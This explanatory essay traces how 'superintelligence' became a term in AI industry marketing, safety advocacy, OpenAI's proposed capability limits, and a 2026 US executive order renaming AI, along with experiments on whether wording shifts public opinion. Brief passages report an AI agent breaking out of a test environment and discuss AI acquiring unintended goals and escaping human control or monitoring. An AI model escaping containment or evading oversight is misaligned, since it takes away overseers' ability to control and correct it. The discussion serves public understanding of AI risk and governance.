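Altman had admitted to Levy in 2023 that the standards were vague and gave OpenAI's board "a lot of control." A great deal of money depended on those standards, and Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, each held an opinion about the technology that matched his company's position under the contract. Altman kept hinting that AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "nonsensical benchmark hacking."

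The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the profit figure as plain commercial logic. The figure is a poor definition of intelligence, but it has some merit as a contract term because disputes about projected profits are easier to settle than disputes about minds.

According to Goldman and Kahn, the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI research of its own and from training models above a certain size, measured in computing power. Siegler suspected that "humanist superintelligence," a phrase Suleyman was already using in interviews that July, might give Microsoft a way to work on the most advanced models anyway.

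A new name would have been a weak defense, though the suspicion is understandable. A general system far beyond human ability would have passed AGI first, and the limit on computing power applied whatever Microsoft called the model. The new label had probably helped Microsoft talk about its ambitions, but the company could act on them only after a new agreement in October 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI independently. The agreement also gave an outside panel the job of checking any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. The superintelligence team came afterward, as Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted.

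The contract also can't explain why the rest of the industry changed its vocabulary. In December Hayden Field's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025), in The Verge, described chief executives "jumping ship for any other term they can find." The article covered Anthropic, Amazon and Google as well as the companies in the dispute. According to a summary of it, *AI Companies Shift Away from "AGI" Terminology in Marketing and Communications*, "AGI" had come to suggest hype, unrealistic expectations and possible regulatory scrutiny, among other things. If executives hoped to avoid scrutiny, "superintelligence" was a strange choice, since most people who knew the word had met it in an argument about extinction. That may be why Meta and Microsoft each put a reassuring adjective in front of it. Others avoided the word, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who disliked "AGI" and preferred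 "powerful AI."

In January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it," Fortune (2025) reported. By that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term," according to a later Fortune (2025) article on the fading enthusiasm for it. He later said in an interview that AGI "kind of went whooshing by," a remark quoted in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* A company that thinks it has passed one goal, or wants investors to think so, needs another. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, an investor's essay, makes this point approvingly, arguing that AGI had a finish line, at least in theory, while superintelligence has no upper bound and can "justify indefinite investment."

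This account fits the later fundraising better than it fits OpenAI's first use of the word. OpenAI's researchers preferred "superintelligence" in 2023 for a stated technical reason, two years before the quarrel over the contract became public. The retreat from "AGI" was also uneven. Siegler noticed Altman returning to "AGI" by July 2025, and OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Meta, which had no such contract, adopted "superintelligence" when it wanted a fresh start after its Llama models disappointed. The companies seem to have adopted the word for several different reasons, which may be why they give it so many meanings.

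### Something to prohibit

The best-known warnings of 2023 did not rely on the word "superintelligence." In March the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4," then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction from AI," which Altman signed and Sunak later quoted. By 2025 several companies had announced that they were building superintelligence, so their opponents could campaign against it by name.

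Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on the problem for more than two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" is artificial superintelligence, which they define much as Bostrom did, as a mind far more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. (The British edition has "Superintelligent AI" in its subtitle and the American edition "Superhuman AI," so even a book on this subject could manage with either word on the cover.)

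Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the system has acquired. They expect those goals to differ from what the developers intended, just as humans invented contraception even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the energy and matter that people depend on, and would be able to take them.

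They therefore asked for an international ban, with monitoring of any collection of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The low limit reflects their doubt that anyone would recognize the dangerous threshold in time. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also worries about AI, objected that the argument relies too heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If systems improve in smaller steps, researchers can study misbehavior in weaker ones and use them to help control the next. The disagreement affects whether "superintelligence" is a useful threshold in law. A ban that begins there could work if progress toward it is gradual and visible, but would come too late if the jump is sudden.

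On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter demand. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks," which is at least as strict as Bostrom's definition.

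The signers had little else in common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and two former national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had been an early supporter of President Trump. The institute released a poll at the same time. (It is also a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

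So many different people could sign partly because the demand did not cover existing products. A signer could use chatbots every day, invest in the companies that make them and disagree with other signers about every other AI policy. OpenAI had used the word to make much the same distinction in 2023, when it asked for strict international control of superintelligence and no licensing for current systems. But OpenAI wanted developers to build superintelligence under supervision, while the signers wanted nobody to build it until the conditions were met.

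The broader wording was less precise. A laboratory could work out whether a planned model was likely to be more powerful than GPT-4, and so whether the 2023 letter applied to it. It would be harder to tell whether a training run counted as developing superintelligence, because the product might not exist for years and the same research could improve ordinary software. The two conditions are also imprecise. A short public statement can leave them undefined, but a statute would have to specify how many scientists could dissent before there was no longer a "broad consensus", and whether "buy-in" means a poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum.

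A ban based on the signers' definition would not cover Microsoft's "medical superintelligence", because it does not outperform people on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban might cover Meta's personal superintelligence, depending on what Zuckerberg meant by the term.

### OpenAI's limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes"

In April 2026, OpenAI changed the benchmark for superintelligence in a paper on taxes, work and other policies for a world that has it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) discusses the paper. An article reposted on europe.pub quotes the company on AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI." Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* shortened this to outperforming the smartest humans, leaving out the condition about AI assistance. That condition is important because a person with a good AI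 system can do far more than one without, so the benchmark rises whenever AI assistants improve.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30, 2026, makes the same kind of moving comparison. They wrote that the wish to keep people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people." Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

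The two men's stated reason goes further than the usual worry about badly designed goals, because it treats the size of the gap between an AI and its makers as a danger in itself. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding."

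A limit on a gap requires some way to measure it. OpenAI backed perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ," as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported. To compute it, a tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is:

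perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gave two successive pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every piece a probability of 1 would score 1.

Perplexity can rank models, but it is a poor measure of how far they exceed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models of the time. By that comparison, AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI would need a further argument to connect a given score with a given lead over humans in science, persuasion or strategy. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who suggested the measure, acknowledged that scores are hard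 to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step before they answer. Faisal adds that OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and they proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. The company's Superalignment team was similarly concerned in 2023 with the point where human supervision fails. A test of monitoring is probably more useful than any score for general intelligence, because it measures the ability to supervise models, which OpenAI is afraid of losing.

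In 2023 Altman and Brockman had treated superintelligence as a single level above AGI and written that trying to stop it would be risky and might not work. Now they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But their first principle concerns how smart superintelligence *becomes*, which assumes that somebody builds it and that it comes in degrees. The signers of the 2025 statement wanted to keep developers from reaching superintelligence without consensus and public support. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could reach it and continue past it, one threshold at a time, as long as their safeguards kept up.

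The 2026 proposal also gives governments a smaller role than the earlier one, which included an international agency with inspectors. Faisal notes that the new proposal does not mention government involvement, although Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours before and Altman himself had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to one that didn't.

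OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the halt came "at a real competitive cost," and they want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. But a company under competitive pressure has a reason to loosen a limit it sets for itself, and nothing in the proposal would stop it from doing so.

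## The 2026 US order to call AI Super Intelligence

By the time Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, the US executive branch had been calling all AI by that name for two months. The change began in July 2025, when President Trump said at the launch of his administration's AI Action Plan that he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence" and wanted a new one. He said the technology wasn't artificial, "it's genius."

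At the time, Hendrix thought this was one of the president's improvisations. But in December 2025 Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws. (An executive order is a president's binding written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot change a statute, and a later president can revoke it.) The administration was already resisting AI regulation before it adopted the new name, so the name did not produce that policy, though it may have had other effects since.

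Trump took up the idea in earnest in September 2026. *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) described protests over data centers, worries about jobs and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, one of whom put the chance of AI destroying humanity above 10 percent. Advisers had told Trump that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. He had disliked the word "artificial" for at least fourteen months by then, so the bad publicity probably explains the timing better than it explains his dislike. Repairing AI's image may still have been a motive, since he complained that the word made AI "sound fake."

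### Fifty thousand votes on Truth Social

On September 19 Trump opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network. The options Hendrix quotes are "Superior Intelligence," "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence." They do not include "Super Intelligence," the name Trump picked three days later. Trump posted several such polls, and Walker reported on September 22 that "superior intelligence" had won at least one of them.

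Supporters of the name can point to a poll with two options. Stanciuc reported that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence," and that the vote came after Trump had announced the new name at the United Nations. If that sequence is right, his followers were endorsing a choice he had already made. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

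Sixty-five percent of 50,000 is 32,500 votes, but the voters were not a random sample. They were people who use the president's network, saw his post and cared enough to answer. The margin of error for a random sample of 50,000, less than half a percentage point, therefore does not apply, and more votes of this kind would not make the result more representative. The final poll also offered only a choice between replacements, so it does not show whether even Trump's followers wanted to replace "artificial intelligence".

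### The speech at the United Nations

Trump announced the change in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22. He said all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use the "much more accurate" word "super" from then on. He seemed unsure whether he could bring this about: "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do, and maybe I don't."

In the speech, Trump also tied the new name to a policy. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in." He compared warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, and mocked the people who gave the climate warnings for changing "global warming" to "climate change." He seemed to think their change of name was a sign of a weak case, though he was promoting a new name for AI himself.

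Trump probably used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because his order defined the term that way a week later. Walker found it unclear whether he meant the word in its existing sense, and the White House did not immediately answer her question. If he did mean that, he was promising to encourage the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban.

Officials began adopting the new term before the order was issued. A State Department official told American diplomats to change every reference to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions" and to say "SI" in remarks and press material. The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the term at the UN Security Council.

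### Executive Order 14434, clause by clause

Trump signed the order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," on September 29. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the signing followed a White House summit with technology executives.

The order begins with reasons for adopting the new term. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. According to the order, today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned then. In a passage that Giella quotes, Trump argues that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence."

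This is a reasonable argument for giving the strongest models a new name, but a much weaker one for applying that name to spam filters as well, as the order does.

The main instruction is that agencies should write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI." The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists the material this covers:

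- official correspondence and public communications
- websites
- reports and policy documents
- other documents that are not statutes

The instruction applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and only to new material. Existing statutes, regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents keep their wording unless someone amends them. An agency that awarded a grant for AI research in August can keep the grant's wording, but should call the subject SI when it announces the results.

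Under the administration's policy, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in "any applicable setting." It is unclear what this requires. An official could decline to repeat a reporter's word, as Secretary Mullin did in November, but could hardly ignore a company's letter asking whether a federal AI rule applies to its product, because the rule itself contains the term "AI."

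The order defines SI using the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence," so readers still have to look up AI to learn what SI means. This keeps the order simple, because no agency has to decide whether a particular system is capable enough to be called SI.

### Sixty days to write a definition

The last main clause, which could matter more, gave Kratsios 60 days to submit proposed legislation. According to Dickey, the proposal had to address a federal definition of "super intelligence," possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action that might be appropriate.

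Kratsios could do this in two ways. He could keep the present definition and change only the term, in which case Congress would be voting on little more than a change of wording. Or he could write a definition that only very capable systems meet. Federal law would then contain a capability threshold, and he would have to settle the questions about domains and human benchmarks that Bostrom left open.

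Wiley Rein expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech at the Security Council, in which he described SI as a source of economic growth and scientific discovery and urged governments not to create international bodies that could hold it back. The firm also named laws that might need changes, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions that authorize federal research. The speech is a good guide to Kratsios's goals for AI policy but is less useful for predicting a definition, since someone who wants faster growth could favor either version.

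The 60 days ended on Saturday, November 28. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether Kratsios submitted one. A draft may exist inside the White House, since some of his recommendations were for the president. Any draft would have no legal effect until Congress passed it.

### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed an accord with senior executives of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Stanciuc's list does not include Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team.

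News reports often covered the accord and the order together, but only the accord deals with what the companies do. The order changes what officials call the technology and places no requirements on the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) added that the audits would be independent, that companies would monitor their own models, and that the accord left room for later federal legislation.

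The phrase "morally binding" overstates the strength of a promise with no legal penalty. Independent audits are probably the most useful part of the accord, because they let someone outside the company check its work. But the agreement is voluntary, so a company that disliked an auditor's findings could withdraw and risk only its reputation and the president's goodwill, though that goodwill may matter a good deal with this president.

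Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance presented much the same arrangement as a strength, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

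On the day Trump adopted "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, he also signed an accord whose safety terms apply only to frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. The accord needed a separate term for the systems people worry about, because "Super Intelligence" in the government's sense also includes programs such as chess engines, which don't need supervision by a company's board.

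### How far the government and the companies have switched

Nine days after signing the order, Trump posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY." Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reported that his own White House was still using the older term. *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the White House page that publishes the order, has itself appeared under a menu that lists "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's top priorities and links to AI.gov.

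The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications" to include the new term. Wiley Rein expected the name to spread to guidance, procurement papers and invitations to apply for federal money. Giella found in December that officials had mostly complied, although some of the largest agencies were using both names.

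The order allows some of that mixture of names. In the Energy Department's announcement about advancing Super Intelligence for science, half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their titles. Two of them, "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS) and MAESTRO, have acronyms that depend partly on the old name. Scientists may well have chosen these titles before the order, and changing them would break some of the acronyms. The State Department page that introduces an SI initiative and then goes back to "AI" looks more like unfinished editing.

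The government has also built a website, si.gov, around the new name. Its home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents three of Trump's 2025 executive orders as orders on Super Intelligence, including one on exporting "the American SI Stack" (chips, models and standards). Trump signed all three more than nine months before the name existed in federal policy. The 2026 order doesn't require anyone to rewrite old documents, and the originals still use "AI."

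The site also uses the word in two senses. Its headline says America is "in a race for Super Intelligence," which makes sense if nobody has superintelligence yet, but under the order's definition America has had it for decades. The site also invites schoolchildren to a Presidential SI Challenge, where they can build things with "powerful tools available today," so SI there means ordinary software. The headline and Trump's similar claim that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" seem to depend on a threshold of capability that the official definition removes.

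New government bodies also use the name. Trump called for an "AI Force" on September 19. By October 4 it had become the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella calls Clayton's group the Super Intelligence Task Force and credits it with new guidance for companies on complying with AI rules. The guidance she links to comes from a Justice Department task force with nearly the same name, which may be a separate body. The White House also has a task force on SI education.

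Several executives adopted the name quickly, including some who had signed the accord. Musk said in early October that he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company SpaceX, as SpaceXSI. Huang defended the term in a television interview on October 14, while he was still Nvidia's chief executive. Zuckerberg used it on Meta's third-quarter earnings call.

These companies have an obvious interest in pleasing the president, and they give up very little by using the new name. The new usage does not seem to have replaced the older meaning inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field." He was plainly not talking about the technology Meta already sells. OpenAI's proposal of November 30 also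 used "superintelligence" in roughly Bostrom's sense, two months after Brockman signed the accord.

Trump addressed the subject again on December 4, telling reporters, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. That concern would not apply to a spam filter, so he was probably also thinking of the strongest systems.

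### California, Congress and other countries

California Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the name almost immediately. His executive order N-10-26, dated September 30, keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at all state agencies, "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government." The order does not conflict in law with Trump's, because each binds only its own government's agencies, although Giella writes that Newsom's directly contradicts Trump's.

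The difference in terms inconveniences people who deal with both the federal and state governments. A company in California might find "SI" in a federal guidance document and "AI" in the statute behind it, in state law and in its own contracts. Dickey, who advises companies on such matters, thinks they should not try to change every reference. They need to keep track of both terms, which may refer to the same systems in one setting and different systems in another.

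Congress is also free to ignore the order. On December 1, Representative Lieu guaranteed that "starting next year," when the newly elected Congress takes office, Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. He cannot commit the other 534 members to this, but any definition that Kratsios proposes has to pass the new Congress.

Trump had hoped that documents around the world would adopt the term as well. Hendrix's timeline of the campaign, which runs to mid-November, includes American officials and executives but no foreign government that adopted it. The Security Council meeting where Kratsios introduced "SI" was officially titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security," and the US mission to the UN kept that title when it published his remarks. American diplomats can follow their instructions to use "Super Intelligence" in papers they write themselves,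 but they need other countries' agreement to use it in negotiated texts.

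## Whether a different word changes public opinion about AI

Ordinary Americans have been slower than federal agencies to take up "Super Intelligence." In late November Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, found that over a month people in all fifty states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence." *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reported that Enten also thought the new name could hurt the president, because Americans are afraid of machines that surpass human intelligence. In a September poll by CNN and SSRS, 88 percent of respondents said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans.

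Trump presumably expects the opposite, that people will like the technology better under a grander name. The renaming should increase demand for regulation if Enten is right, and probably reduce it if Trump is. Search figures can't show who is right, because they measure which name people type and not what they think of the technology.

Researchers usually test whether a word changes opinion by randomly assigning people to see different wordings. Random assignment gives the groups the same mix of ages, party affiliations and earlier opinions, apart from chance differences. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause. Several teams have run such experiments with other names for AI.

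### Experiments that change only the words

The wording test closest to regulation predates ChatGPT. In a survey, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, Appendix C) asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that a technology should be carefully managed, calling it "AI" for some respondents, "robots" for others and "AI and robots" for others. On a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement), the averages were 1.49 for "AI," 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots." Differences at least this large would occur about 15 percent of the time even if the words had no effect, and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the term did not change the answers.

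This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. The figures are consistent with the word "robots" either lowering agreement by almost 0.2 points or having no effect.

The statement was also very hard to disagree with. In the United States, 82 percent of people agreed with it, including 52 percent who totally agreed, and only 6 percent disagreed, so no label could have raised agreement much. The result is also weak evidence about support for particular laws, because someone could agree that AI needs careful management and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

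Zhang and Dafoe ran a second wording experiment in the same survey. They gave each respondent one of four terms ("AI," "automation," "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. The list included Google Search, Netflix recommendations, driverless cars and drones. This time the term changed the answers for nine of the ten applications, all except robots that interact socially with people, even after a correction for running ten tests at once. Respondents who saw "automation" picked about one more application than those who saw "AI," after controlling for time spent on the survey.

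The wording changed what people had in mind in one experiment, but in the other it did not detectably change the view that the technology needs careful management. A label has to change both to affect regulation through public opinion.

People associate even the word "AI" with quite different things. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) asked Americans which technology the term brought to mind. Answers ranged from chatbots to smartwatches and science fiction. "Super Intelligence" might lead more people to think of science fiction, but it might make no difference to someone who thinks of ChatGPT either way.

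A German team found clearer effects, mostly on impressions of a system rather than on policy. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues collected ten terms that earlier researchers had used for much the same kind of system, including "algorithm," "computer," "robot," "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model."

In the first of two experiments, 397 people each saw one term with almost no context. They rated how complex, familiar, controllable, tangible, humanlike and competent the thing it described seemed. They also judged whether it or a human would be better at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. In the second experiment, 622 people read short scenarios from a well-known earlier study, with different terms inserted, and judged how fair and trustworthy the system was.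 The terms affected both perceived properties, such as complexity, and evaluations, such as trust. Langer and colleagues concluded that people could choose terms strategically to influence how others see a system.

The first experiment behind that conclusion was small for the number of terms it tested, with about 40 people for each of the ten. With groups that size, it could reliably detect a difference between two terms only if the difference was at least about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is large for a change of one word. Small studies are also likely to overstate the differences they do find between particular terms. "Superintelligence" was not among the ten, and participants were not asked whether they wanted the system regulated.

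The most thorough experiment also gives the most reason to doubt that wording changes public opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines language that attributes human abilities to machines. Critics have often blamed such language for hype and misplaced trust, usually without testing whether it causes them.

Hou and colleagues edited neutral news articles, press releases and white papers about AI into two versions. One version included the claim that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them." They made a similar pair of texts about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each participant read seven or eight pages in one version and answered questions about AI before and after.

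The team recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 of 900 responses, dropping people who did badly on a reading test. The questions covered five subjects:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether it will replace human workers
- how well safety testing works
- whether its overall effect on society is good or bad

The humanlike language had no effect on these views, or only a small one. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect and the hypothesis of no effect. An ordinary significance test can miss an effect because the sample is too small, whereas a Bayes factor can provide evidence that the effect is small or absent. Around 360 people read each style, enough for a conventional test to reliably detect a shift of about a fifth of a standard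 deviation.

One weakness is that the reading test came after the texts. It removed 38 of the 200 people who read the plainer text about language models and 25 of those who read the humanlike one. The remaining groups may therefore have differed slightly despite random assignment, though probably not by enough to hide a large effect.

### Why some words mattered and others didn't

The results probably differ in large part because participants had different amounts of other information. Participants in Langer and colleagues' first experiment had little besides a term, so they had to form an impression from it. Hou and colleagues' participants had several pages describing what the systems did, and the choice of verbs apparently added little. Langer and colleagues expected words to matter most when people know little about a system.

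The studies also measured different outcomes. "Artificial intelligence" could easily sound more complicated than "computer program," but it is less clear why the term would change whom people blame when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The studies that gave participants less information also tended to ask about first impressions, so it would take a new experiment to separate the effect of the information from that of the question asked.

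Both explanations suggest that the name "Super Intelligence" would have a modest effect. Voters who see it only in a headline are in much the same position as Langer and colleagues' participants, and may come away with an inflated idea of what the software can do. The name would probably have less influence on voters who use a chatbot at work, because they already know a good deal about the software from experience.

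The findings of Hou and colleagues may not apply to the term "Super Intelligence", for two reasons. The researchers changed descriptions of the technology but kept its name, while "Super Intelligence" changes the name and makes a claim about ability. They also measured opinion immediately after one reading, and they acknowledge that small effects could accumulate when people meet the same language repeatedly over a long time. A government-wide change of vocabulary would create that repeated exposure if agencies stuck to it.

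### Texts that bring new arguments

Hou and colleagues included a fifth group of 97 people, who read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons." These readers changed their views substantially and afterward described a chatbot in more humanlike terms.

The researchers added this group mainly to check that a single session could change anyone's mind. Without it, a skeptic could have argued that the main experiment found no effect because the sessions, which averaged 38 minutes, were too short to change people's views of AI. The result also illustrates emphasis framing. It doesn't show which part of the text persuaded participants, or whether they still held the new views a week later.

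A sentence or two of argument may do much less. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their strongest models, YouGov split 1,000 American adult citizens at random among three versions of a question:

- The plain version gave no arguments and asked only for people's views on "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development." Support was 57 percent, with 22 percent opposed.
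- A second version first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity." Support was 61 percent, with 19 percent opposed.
- A third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits." Support was 60 percent, with 20 percent opposed.

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. The data are consistent with that, but the poll was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Each version had about 333 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions was about 7.5 percentage points. The four-point rise from the first version to the second could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect.

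All three versions called the technology "AI," so YouGov was testing arguments, not labels. A few days earlier, it had put the second version to more than 20,000 adults, and 69 percent supported a pause. In the later poll, the same wording got 61 percent. The order of the questions had changed, the letter was less fresh in the news, and the later sample was limited to citizens. Together, these changes moved the answer more than either argument did, and a pollster who had also changed the label might well have attributed the difference to it.

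The same two polls also asked how concerned people were that AI could end the human race. YouGov had wondered whether a preceding question about machines overtaking human intelligence was leading people to worry about extinction. In the second poll, it removed that question, asked about the pause later in the survey and listed eight other ways humanity might end. The results barely differed, with 46 percent at least somewhat concerned both times.

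### What polls on superintelligence have asked

The best-known poll on the subject probably didn't test the word "superintelligence." Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the results on October 19, three days before it released its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI," meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks," which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

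The long description gave examples of what such systems could do, including outmaneuvering human organizations and designing better AI, and named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intended to build them. According to the description, many researchers thought the step from expert-level AI to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. It ended with mentions of "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks." Someone who has just read this probably doesn't rely much on the label.

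Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should wait until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The paper presents these results as a strong consensus, but the 64 percent combines two different positions. Thirty percent chose "never," and about 34 percent would accept the technology on those conditions.

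Answers about particular rules were less settled. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. But regulation "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which had 64 percent support. Given those percentages, more than a third of respondents must have supported both the pharmaceutical and software models, even though a drug company has to prove that its product works before selling it and a software company usually doesn't. People seem to like the idea of regulation without having decided what kind they want. A label could influence that choice more than it could affect general worry, which is already widespread.

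In late September 2026 the same firm, a public affairs and communications company, asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI." It defined the term as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Including a definition was sensible because Trump was giving all AI nearly the same name at about that time, and some voters might otherwise have thought the question was about ChatGPT.

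Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported in September on a third poll, in which 68 percent of voters supported a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Because the bill combines both measures, the poll doesn't measure support for either one alone.

### Why one wording is not enough

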